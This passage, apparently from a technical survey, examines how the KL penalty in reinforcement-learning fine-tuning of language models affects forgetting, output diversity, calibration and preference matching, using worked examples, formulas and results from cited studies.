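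The advantage must therefore come from larger changes or from difficulties in training. Lin and colleagues favour the first explanation and argue that averaging combines useful features from both models, especially in the lower layers. They improved the trade-off further by using a different $c$ for each block of layers, much as ridge regression shrinks some directions more than others. But their PPO runs were unstable, and with $\beta$ below 0.05 the model collapsed before reaching its highest reward. They also needed a separate training run for each value of $\beta$, but could try any number of averages with a single finished model. The result comes from small models of 2023 and may be partly due to how hard PPO was to tune.

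### Training on the model's own samples

Newer work suggests that forgetting depends on where the training responses come from. When a program checks only whether an answer is correct, many different policies earn the full reward.

**Example D.** The reference model gives two correct responses to a prompt, with probabilities 0.20 and 0.05, and is wrong the rest of the time. Any policy that gives only these two responses gets a perfect score. The one closest to the reference keeps their 4:1 ratio, giving them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Its KL divergence from the reference is $\log 4 \approx 1.4$ nats, compared with $\log 20 \approx 3.0$ nats for a policy that always gives the rarer response.

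Supervised training on someone else's answers may lead to the second policy if those answers resemble the rarer response. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the responses itself. An idealised update that multiplies each probability by a factor depending only on the reward leaves the odds between the two correct responses at four to one. This update therefore leads to the perfect policy nearest the starting model, even without a penalty.

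In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this idea by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning with $\beta = 0$. They tried dozens of settings for each method and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on the old ones. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores only with substantial forgetting, most of all for mathematics.

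A smaller experiment helped explain the difference. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to recognise both digits and items of clothing, then fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even label for an even digit. The KL divergence from the original network, measured on the new task alone, predicted how much the network forgot about clothing, with an $R^2$ of 0.96 across both training methods. The corresponding $R^2$ for the language models was 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL(reference || policy), the opposite direction to the usual penalty.

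They then worked out the set of labels that solves the digit task with the smallest possible divergence. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, and supervised training on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning caused about as much as reinforcement learning itself. Forgetting therefore depended on the distribution that the network learned, and reinforcement learning helped by finding one close to the starting distribution. After further comparisons, they attributed the benefit to sampling from the current policy rather than to lowering the probability of wrong answers, which reinforcement learning also does.

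How close this anchor keeps a model to its start depends on how often the starting model already succeeds. If the starting model solves a problem one time in a thousand, even the nearest perfect policy for that problem is $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$ nats away. The anchor also does not protect against a faulty reward, because sampling from the current policy finds the nearest high-scoring policy whether or not the reward is correct.

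Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, study forgetting in a model with only two kinds of output, old and new. Let $m$ be the probability that the policy gives to the old kind. If the two kinds don't overlap and the policy already represents both perfectly, supervised training on new data alone minimises

$$\log \frac{1}{1-m},$$

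which is smallest at $m = 0$. The old behaviour disappears even though the model had learned it perfectly. Mixing a fraction of old examples into the data preserves that fraction. By contrast, minimising KL(policy || target), where the target gives the old kind a probability of $a$, leads to

$$m \log\frac{m}{a} + (1-m)\log\frac{1-m}{1-a},$$

which is smallest at $m = a$.

This second result applies to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the target is a tilted policy that still contains the old behaviour. It does not cover $\beta = 0$. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also show that a recent method, which samples from its own policy and favours the highest rewards, can lose the old behaviour if its KL penalty is too weak.

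The two papers are compatible because they describe different kinds of forgetting. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, the old abilities involved other prompts, which the new reward did not directly affect. In the two-kind model, old and new outputs compete for the same probability. If the old outputs earn less reward, sampling from the policy does not protect them.

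## Effects on the diversity of outputs

The penalty was introduced partly to keep a model's outputs varied. The exact optimum of the penalised objective preserves some kinds of diversity, but trained models often lose them, and much of the loss can happen before reinforcement learning begins.

### Ways to measure diversity

The entropy of a policy, $-\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y)$, is zero if the policy always gives the same response and $\log N$ if it chooses evenly among $N$ responses. The collision probability,

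$$\mathrm{coll}(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)^2,$$

is the chance that two independent samples coincide. Its inverse is an effective number of responses, which equals $N$ for an even choice among $N$. Experimenters also draw $k$ responses and count the distinct answers. On tasks with a checker they often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct.

These measures can disagree. In Example D from the previous section, the reference gives two correct responses with probabilities 0.20 and 0.05, and its other responses are all wrong. The effective number in the next table covers only the correct responses.

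| Policy | Accuracy | Effective number | Distinct correct responses in 16 samples | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.25 | 1.47 | 1.53 | 0.99 |
| Perfect policy nearest the reference | 1 | 1.47 | 1.97 | 1 |
| Always the more common correct response | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both perfect policies have the same pass@16, although one of them has lost a correct response. Pass@16 falls only if training makes the model converge on a wrong answer to some prompts. A model that is right 10% of the time on a prompt has a pass@16 of 81%, which drops to zero if it always gives the same wrong answer. Entropy has the opposite problem, because it falls even when the model loses only incorrect responses.

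Long responses almost never repeat exactly, so researchers measure diversity by comparing the responses' wording or their embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that the two measures can move in opposite directions. Fine-tuning raised one model's score for varied wording in stories from 0.23 to 0.80, but lowered the average distance in meaning between the stories from 0.54 to 0.20.

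### What the exact optimum preserves

The log-odds formula implies that responses with equal reward keep the same probability ratio as under the reference, at any positive $\beta$. If a checker gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to the rest, the tilted policy approaches the always-correct policy nearest the reference as $\beta$ falls to zero. With no penalty, all always-correct policies earn the same reward, even one that gives only a single answer. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, describes this tie as a degeneracy that the penalty resolves.

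The penalty preserves the reference model's relative probabilities for correct answers, so a correct answer that the reference rarely produces stays rare compared with the others. GX-Chen and colleagues also count this as a failure, because they call a policy diverse only if all high-reward responses have high probability.

When rewards differ, the outcome depends on $\beta$. A better but rarer response $b$ becomes as likely as a more common response $a$ when

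$$\beta = \frac{r(b) - r(a)}{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}.$$

In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, the better response has a reward of 1 and a reference log probability of −5.95, while the more common response has a reward of 0.75 and a reference log probability of −4.05. The optimal policy makes them equally likely at $\beta \approx 0.13$. At $\beta = 0.15$, the common response is 1.3 times as likely as the better one. At 0.10 the better one is 1.8 times as likely, and at 0.01 it is about ten billion times as likely. A very weak penalty, such as the $\beta$ of 0.001 in their earlier example with a reward gap of 0.1, makes the optimal policy itself almost deterministic unless the best rewards are exactly tied.

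A divergence budget protects diversity only if it is small. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, prove that the collision probabilities of two distributions differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence between them. The bound therefore limits the change to 0.1 for a budget of 0.01 nats, but gives no limit for a budget of one nat or more. In Example D, a policy that gives only the rarer correct response has a divergence of just 3.0 nats, less than a third of the budget that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for one task.

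### Diversity with and without a penalty in a planning task

In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove that, in a simple model of planning, diversity keeps falling if training has no penalty. The task is to find a path through a network of nodes. For example, each node could be an arrangement of toy blocks, linked to the arrangements one move away. The model names one node after another and earns a reward of 1 if the whole path is valid.

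Suppose the model has learned to avoid every invalid move, but several valid ones remain. Every path now earns the same reward, so each update raises the probability of whichever move the model happened to sample. The resulting changes to the model's output scores average to zero across samples. However, KL(uniform || policy) is a convex function of the scores, so by Jensen's inequality, these changes still increase it on average. The policy therefore drifts away from choosing evenly among the valid moves.

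This proof uses the raw reward. Many algorithms subtract the average reward for the prompt, so once every sampled response is correct, the update is zero and the drift stops.

With a penalty, the settled policy gives each move either zero probability or a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{move})\, e^{P(\text{valid path} \mid \text{move})/\beta}.$$

This is a tilted policy applied one move at a time. Because a move can have zero probability, training can also settle on a policy that has already lost some valid moves.

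Wang and colleagues tested the theory on a one-layer transformer and a random network of 100 nodes. Without a penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs of start and end nodes. The number of different correct paths in 100 samples kept falling until one was left for each pair, and accuracy on new pairs also began to fall. When they varied only the strength of the penalty, a stronger penalty preserved more paths but lowered training accuracy.

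How much accuracy a penalty costs depends on the starting model. If the reference is right with probability $a$ and rewards are 0 or 1, the tilted policy is right with probability

$$\frac{a\, e^{1/\beta}}{1 - a + a\, e^{1/\beta}}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, a reference model that is right 90% of the time improves to 96%, but one that is right 10% of the time reaches only 23%. Wang and colleagues therefore argue for the penalty only when the base model is already reasonably capable. With a weak base model, the penalty mostly preserves mistakes and discourages valid moves that the model has rarely tried.

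### Why penalised models still collapse

GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to produce a random integer that was either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1 if it was in the right format, and the model initially produced 1 more often than 2. They ran ordinary penalised training several times at each of several penalty strengths, with $\beta$ between 0.001 and 0.03. All but one of these runs collapsed onto a single number, usually 1.

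The exact optimum of the penalised objective keeps the base model's ratio between the two numbers, so the objective does not explain why one of them disappears. The cause must lie in how training approaches that optimum, and several mechanisms are possible.

**Updates weighted by probability.** In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) analyse gradient ascent on the expected reward, without a KL term. Let $p_i$ be the probability of answer $i$ and let $A_i$ be its reward minus the current average. Gradient ascent changes the answer's score at the rate $p_i A_i$, so

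$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i A_i - p_j A_j.$$

If two answers have the same reward, the more probable one gains probability faster. In Example D, the odds between the two correct responses grow from 4:1 to about 50:1 by the time accuracy reaches 99%. The idealised update from the previous section would keep them at 4:1.

Among equally rewarded answers, the collapse slows as the wrong answers disappear, because $A_i$ shrinks toward zero. Sinha and colleagues therefore overstate its speed in this case when they describe it as exponential and unavoidable. A KL penalty pushes the odds back toward the reference ratio, but gradient ascent weights this push by the answer's probability too. With $\beta = 0.001$ and an answer whose probability has fallen to 0.001, the push is only a few millionths. Such an answer appears in fewer than 2% of groups of 16 samples, so most updates contain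 no direct information about it.

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) considers a learner that samples from the base model and assigns zero reward to any response it has not seen. In Example D, eight samples include the more common correct response 83% of the time and the rarer one 34%. If the learner sees only the more common one, the penalised optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ raises the odds in its favour from 4:1 to about 88,000:1. This happens even with exact optimisation, because the learner wrongly estimates the rarer response's reward as zero.

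Dymetman's example shows that fine-tuning can reduce diversity when the policy cannot represent the optimum. There are 27 possible sequences of three tokens, and the nine that begin and end with the same token are correct. The policy's choice of last token depends only on the middle token, so it cannot represent the reference restricted to correct sequences. That restricted reference puts about 49% of its probability on the six correct sequences that contain two different tokens. At $\beta = 0.2$, the policy puts 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token throughout. At $\beta = 0.1$, it puts 97% on just one of those three.

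The policy's limited flexibility explains only part of this collapse. The model can represent a policy spread over all three repeated sequences, which is just as accurate as one that always gives a single sequence and is closer to the reference. The final narrowing to one sequence is therefore a failure of the optimiser. Real language models are far more flexible than this toy model, and Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction for them.

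**Differences between strategies.** Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, group responses into strategies that training reinforces or suppresses together. They prove that the penalised optimum over strategies concentrates on the best one when its reward advantage is large compared with $\beta$. Suppose two strategies are equally likely under the reference and succeed 90% and 80% of the time. At $\beta = 0.01$, if a policy can only choose between strategies, the optimum favours the better one by 22,000 to 1. If the policy can also suppress the failed attempts within each strategy, the optimum favours the better one by only 9 to 8. A model that cannot predict which attempts will fail is closer to the first case, so it can come to strongly favour one strategy even though every correct response earns the same reward.

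Huang and colleagues found that the accuracy of Qwen and Phi models improved for a while and then dropped abruptly under five training recipes, two of which included a divergence penalty. They attribute the drop to the models losing alternative strategies.

### Adjusting the reward to keep rare answers

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to change the reward. Let $z$ be the good response to which the reference gives the highest probability, where "good" means a reward above some threshold. For every good response $y$ in the batch, they replace the reward with

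$$r(z) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

In the log-odds formula, the added term cancels the reference's preference between good responses, so they are all equally likely at the new optimum. The reference's preferences still apply to the other responses. In Example D at $\beta = 0.1$, the rarer correct response gets a bonus of 0.14. With this adjustment, many runs of the experiment with 1 and 2 ended close to an even split while still earning nearly the full reward.

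The results for open-ended chat are less clear. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model and counted how many functionally different answers it gave to each prompt. The base model averaged 4.0, and the models trained with two standard algorithms averaged 4.0 and 3.9. Training with the adjusted reward gave 4.1 with the usual penalty and 4.6 with a penalty on KL(reference || policy). The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the 4.6 stands out. The distance in meaning between answers fell from 0.22 to 0.19 in every trained model, with or without the adjusted reward.

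More diversity also does not always help. When Gai and colleagues gave a bonus to every response with low probability under the base model, performance improved on Countdown, a number puzzle with many solutions, but got worse on MATH500. They therefore recommend restricting the bonus to correct responses, as GX-Chen and colleagues do with their adjustment.

### Dividing the loss between noise and the objective

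Skobelev and colleagues write down an identity that separates these causes. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy from one random training run and $\pi^*$ the tilted policy for the true reward. Let $p$ be the distribution one would like to match, such as the answers people give. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{coll}(\hat\pi)] - \mathrm{coll}(p) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{coll}(\hat\pi)] - \mathrm{coll}(\pi^*)}_{\text{fitting gap}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{coll}(\pi^*) - \mathrm{coll}(p)}_{\text{objective gap}}.$$

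The objective gap resembles bias, because it remains even with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser. The fitting gap contains variance, but also any systematic error from the optimiser or the limits of the model. With $b = \mathbb{E}[\hat\pi] - \pi^*$, it equals

$$\sum_y \mathrm{Var}\big(\hat\pi(y)\big) + \sum_y b(y)^2 + 2\sum_y \pi^*(y)\, b(y).$$

Only the last sum can be negative. The variance appears because the collision probability is quadratic in the policy, whereas expected reward is linear. Suppose two responses are equally good and each training run collapses onto one of them at random. The average policy over many runs is split evenly between the two and no reward is lost, but any single released model gives only one response. Lower variance therefore directly increases diversity, just as it directly reduces squared error.

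The next table shows how a stronger penalty affects both gaps. The reference assigns probability 0.5 to each of two responses, so its collision probability is 0.5. In the middle column, the responses' true rewards are equal, but the estimated difference between them has normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. In the last column, the true difference is 0.1 and the estimate has no noise.

| β | Average collision probability, noise only | Collision probability, true difference only |
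|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

If the reference is the distribution to match, the excess over 0.5 is entirely variance in the middle column and entirely an objective gap in the last. More preference data would remove only the variance. At $\beta = 0.01$ the two kinds of collapse look almost the same, so a developer who sees only the finished model can't tell whether more data would help. Skobelev and colleagues present the identity as a way of accounting for the two parts and do not measure either in a model trained on preferences.

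### Losses that begin with supervised data

Karouzos and colleagues measured how output diversity changed during the training of Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion parameters. The Think and Instruct versions were both trained with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, but on different data. The RL-Zero versions were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 outputs per prompt from each of 13 models on 15 tasks and measured the average distance in meaning between the final answers. The table gives the change at each stage as a share of the base model's diversity.

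| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Most of the loss of diversity came from supervised fine-tuning, which involves no reward or preference comparisons. Think's supervised data consisted of about 2.3 million reasoning traces from only two other models. Instruct started from the supervised Think model and then trained on examples from more varied sources, which restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity. Supervised training minimises KL(data || policy), so a model that fits narrow data well becomes narrow itself. A penalty during later reinforcement learning would at best preserve the remaining diversity, since its reference would usually be the supervised model.

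The 93% for RL-Zero is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves diversity without a KL penalty. The RL-Zero models were trained without one, but they improved little on some tasks, and a model that has barely changed will keep its diversity. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they scored between 50% and 61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. On the same problems, Instruct's reinforcement learning stage removed 37% of the base model's diversity. The study has no matching runs with a penalty, so it shows which stage reduced diversity but not how much of the loss a penalty would have prevented.

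Some of the lost diversity came from incorrect outputs. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct outputs, less than 10% of the decline remained on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. About 60% remained for mathematics and 83% for IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions.

The narrowing among correct answers has practical drawbacks. On a set of algebra problems, one RL-Zero model and the Think model with its reasoning suppressed were both right about 49% of the time, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 points and the Think model's by 7.

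Supervised data can also restore diversity. Skobelev and colleagues asked four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters to answer three opinion surveys as members of particular demographic groups. For three of the models, two of the model's answers for a group matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the answers of two people from that group. They then trained low-rank adapters on real responses, with no reference model in the loss. With more than about 3,000 examples, the median ratio of model agreement to human agreement was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey.

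With fewer examples, one model's value rose from near 1 to a peak of 2.2 before recovering. This is consistent with the fitting gap in the identity, which more data from the right population can close. It also shows that supervised fine-tuning doesn't inherently cause collapse.

### Varying only the reference term

DPO and SimPO differ in more than whether they use a reference model, so comparing the diversity of the models they produce would not isolate the reference's effect. Their exact optima, however, can be compared directly. If raters are evenly split between two 200-token responses, DPO keeps the reference model's odds between them, while SimPO makes them equally likely.

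If 73% of raters prefer one response, DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ shifts the log-odds by 10 nats from their reference value. SimPO with $b = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$ gives the preferred response a lead of 0.82 nats per token, or about 165 nats in total for responses of about 200 tokens. SimPO's optimum spreads probability more evenly than DPO's when raters are divided, but is usually far more concentrated when they favor one response. Training normally stops well before either optimum, so this comparison predicts only the direction in which each loss pushes, not the diversity of finished models.

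In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) varied the strength of the pull toward the base model by itself. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions in which two cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, lead to different reasonable answers. They trained models to favour one side, using DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1. After the same number of steps, models trained with a weaker pull were harder to steer to the other side, even with explicit instructions to answer from that perspective.

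For RLHF, they calculated the expected reward and the KL divergence exactly over the answer options, so noise from sampling responses did not affect the result. They also deliberately made the training signal one-sided. The result is therefore mainly evidence about the objective gap, namely that a stronger penalty preserves more of the base model's range when the reward favours one view.

Besides changing their usual answers, the models lost some of their ability to answer from the opposing perspective. In a larger set of runs that used supervised fine-tuning, most failures to follow that perspective occurred on questions where the model could no longer identify which answer matched it. Further training only on identifying the matching answer restored much of the models' ability to adopt either side, and their default answers stayed mostly the same.

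## Effects on calibration

Reward training changes how often a model gives each answer, and therefore how well its confidence predicts whether the answer is right. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Pretrained models are often close to calibrated, so the reference policy can be a good target for calibration.

### Measuring calibration and confidence

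Researchers usually sort $N$ answers into ten bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE),

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\, \big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

where $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of correct answers in bin $m$ and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is the average confidence there. Suppose a model gives half of its answers with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, and gives the rest with 60% confidence and gets 60% right. Its ECE is $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.10$.

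A model that reports its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not), penalises both miscalibration and uninformative confidence.

One can measure a model's confidence by its token probabilities, which works well for multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers. For longer answers, one can sample many responses, group them by meaning so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer, and use the largest group's share as the confidence. One can also ask the model to state a percentage. These measures can disagree. For example, a model that has already reasoned its way to an answer may give it a token probability near 1, even if another sample would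 have reached a different answer.

### Why training for reward produces overconfidence

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives 70% confidence to answers that are right 60% of the time. Its average loss, the negative log probability of the correct answer, is 0.696. Lowering the confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673, so if the model can easily learn this correction, pretraining should already have made it.

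There is a proof that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when its loss can't be lowered by any correction that multiplies the probability of its most likely answer by a factor depending on its confidence, then renormalises. Tilting a reference policy by a reward is the same operation, but reward training chooses the factor to increase reward.

In Example E, a model faces many questions it cannot tell apart, each with answers A and B. A is right 60% of the time, and the reference gives it a probability of 0.6. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, so A earns 0.6 on average and B earns 0.4. The tilted policy therefore raises the log-odds of A by $0.2/\beta$.

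| Policy | Probability of A | Calibration error | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Tilted, β = 1 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Tilted, β = 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Tilted, β → 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The penalty limits the loss of calibration, but the model stays calibrated only if it doesn't move from the reference at all. The reference's probabilities already reflect that A is usually right, and training on the reward adds the same information a second time. Always choosing the reference's more probable answer would also earn a reward of 0.60, and the reference's 60% would still be an accurate measure of confidence.

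The rewards in this example contain no noise, so more data would not reduce the overconfidence, which is a bias of the objective. Pulling toward the reference helps because the reference's probabilities happen to be right. If the reference were underconfident, some movement away from it would improve calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues find such underconfidence in base models that reason step by step about school mathematics. The most common answer is almost always correct, but many samples disagree with it. Their theory does not predict calibration here because the model cannot predict its answer before doing the reasoning.

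### Calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known measurement of how post-training affects calibration. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the pretrained model's token probabilities closely matched its accuracy, and post-training made the match much worse. The two versions were about equally accurate on multiple-choice questions from a separate set of exams. This pattern is what we would expect from Example E if post-training mostly raised the probability of answers that were already the most likely. But OpenAI withheld the details of its training method, so the penalty's contribution cannot be determined from this comparison.

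Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, measuring agreement among 50 samples per question. Nearly all the base models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered without step-by-step reasoning. Many of the instruction-tuned models were poorly calibrated under the same condition, usually because they were overconfident. Among three versions of one Mistral model, the base and supervised fine-tuned versions were better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO.

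DPO can produce poorly calibrated models even though its loss includes a reference policy. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) points out that DPO fits the probability that a rater prefers one response to another, rather than the probability of the response. To predict preferences accurately, the model must shift probability toward the preferred responses, whether or not the resulting probabilities match any real frequency.

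Reasoning models show a similar pattern. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. On mathematics competition problems, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, though many answers were still wrong. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) attributes the rising confidence partly to clipping, which in practice favours increases in probability, and partly to GRPO giving every token in a successful response the same credit. According to its analysis, the KL term mainly pulls probabilities back toward the reference model's.

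### How much of this the penalty prevents

There is little direct evidence of how the penalty affects calibration. None of these studies measures calibration error while varying only $\beta$, so the size of the effect in Example E is still a prediction.

The closest comparison of losses with and without a reference is in *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), which started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. SimPO, which has no reference, ended with an accuracy of 45.4% and an ECE of 0.390. A bounded variant of DPO reached 47.7% and 0.361, and standard DPO reached an accuracy of 47.1%. *The Alignment Paradox* attributes SimPO's overconfidence to the missing reference and the constant margin in its loss. But if a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so the 2.3-point gap in accuracy could account for most of the 2.9-point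 gap in ECE. SimPO's other differences from DPO may also contribute.

There is better evidence that a pretrained model contains useful information about confidence. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) adjusts a finished model's confidence to match that of a pretrained model, without needing to know the correct answers. For a Llama model trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, this reduced the expected calibration error on medical exam questions from 25.2% to 5.4%. It also reduced GPT-4o's error from 21.2% to 7.0%, using a pretrained model from a different developer. A developer can recover much of the lost calibration after training, without restricting what the model learns. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) instead fine-tunes such models further with an added calibration loss.

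### Matching divided opinion

For questions of taste, there may be no correct answer to be confident about, but a model's outputs can still match or misrepresent the range of human opinion. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call a policy preference matching if

$$\pi(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(y')}}.$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, such a policy chooses between two responses in the same proportions as the raters. The tilted policy multiplies the reference's odds by the raters' odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. Even with a perfect reward model, it matches the raters in general only if $\beta = 1$ and the reference is uniform. The next table shows the effect when 60% of raters prefer response A to response B.

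| Reference probability of A | Tilted, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

With $\beta = 1$, the policy leans toward the view the reference favours, which may be the minority view. A smaller $\beta$ amplifies the majority view. Even when the reference already matches the raters, as in the third row, the policy overstates their preference. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which one view disappears, preference collapse, and show that replacing KL with another divergence from the same general family does not remove the bias.

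To find a penalty that does, they start with an unknown function $R$ of the policy's own probabilities and maximise

$$\sum_i \pi_i\big(r_i + R(\pi_i)\big)$$

with the probabilities summing to one. At the optimum, $r_i + R(\pi_i) + \pi_i R'(\pi_i)$ must be the same for every response. If the optimum is also to match preferences, $r_i$ must equal $\log \pi_i$ plus a constant. Combining the two conditions gives

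$$\frac{d}{d\pi}\big[\pi R(\pi)\big] = -\log \pi + \text{constant}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R(\pi) = -\log \pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

The terms with $C_1$ and $C_2$ add a constant to the objective. The other terms are the expected reward and the policy's entropy, which has a weight of exactly 1. The entropy term is equivalent to a KL penalty toward a uniform reference with $\beta = 1$, so an objective that matches preferences cannot include a pull toward the pretrained model.

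A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained without that pull produced unnatural text, as one would expect from a uniform target. Its perplexity (the inverse of the typical probability per token) was 2,344, compared with about 7 under the usual penalty. Xiao and colleagues therefore brought the reference back conditionally. The entropy term applies when the reference probability is above a threshold $\alpha$, and the ordinary KL penalty applies below it. The reference then determines which text counts as natural, but no longer influences the proportions among natural responses.

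The mismatch is the KL divergence between the policy's and the reward model's preferences over pairs of sampled responses. At the best settings, the conditional method lowered it from 2.23 to 1.57 for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and from 1.16 to 0.68 for a smaller model, but the preferences were still far from matching.

The measure is also questionable because it compares the probabilities of exact wordings. A longer response is usually much less probable than a shorter one, so the measure can show a strong preference between two responses that express the same opinion. The thresholds that worked best, between 0.1 and 0.5, are far above the probability of any long response. They can only have an effect if the method applies them to single tokens or adjusts for length, but the theorem is about whole responses.

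Xiao and colleagues varied the penalty strength $\beta$, but they also divided the reward by $\beta$ in the preferences that the policy was supposed to match, so their results don't show how penalty strength affects agreement with a fixed population. They want the policy to match preferences only on prompts without a single correct answer.

### Rewarding calibration directly

If the aim is accurate confidence, a developer can include it in the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to give an answer and a stated confidence $q$, and pay it

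$$\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \big(q - \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\big)^2,$$

which is the usual reward for correctness minus the Brier score. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$p - \big[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\big] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The best stated confidence is therefore $q = p$, and the best answer is the one most likely to be right. In Example E, answer A scores 0.36 with 60% confidence and 0.20 with full confidence, while answer B scores 0.16 with 40% confidence.

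The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so its expected value is best when the stated confidence equals the true probability. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests penalising the absolute difference between confidence and correctness, which lacks this property. In Example E, the average penalty would be 0.48 for a confidence of 60% but only 0.40 for a confidence of 100%. Even a proper scoring rule can favour a deliberately wrong answer. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, answering A with 60% confidence would get an average reward of about −0.07, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would get 0.

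Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model without a KL penalty on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the answers to many questions were uncertain. The next table also includes a separate classifier that predicts whether answers from the model trained only for correctness are right. The other tasks are six benchmarks that the models were not trained on.

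| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other tasks | ECE on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same model with a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with the Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With a reward for correctness alone, the expected calibration error (ECE) in both settings was almost exactly 1 minus the accuracy, as it would be if the model always gave a confidence near 100%. Its ECE on HotpotQA fell only because it answered more questions correctly. Adding the Brier score to the reward nearly eliminated the error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other tasks, it halved the base model's ECE to 0.21, which is still high, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. *Decoupling Reasoning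 and Confidence* compared existing methods of improving calibration and found that they also reduced accuracy.

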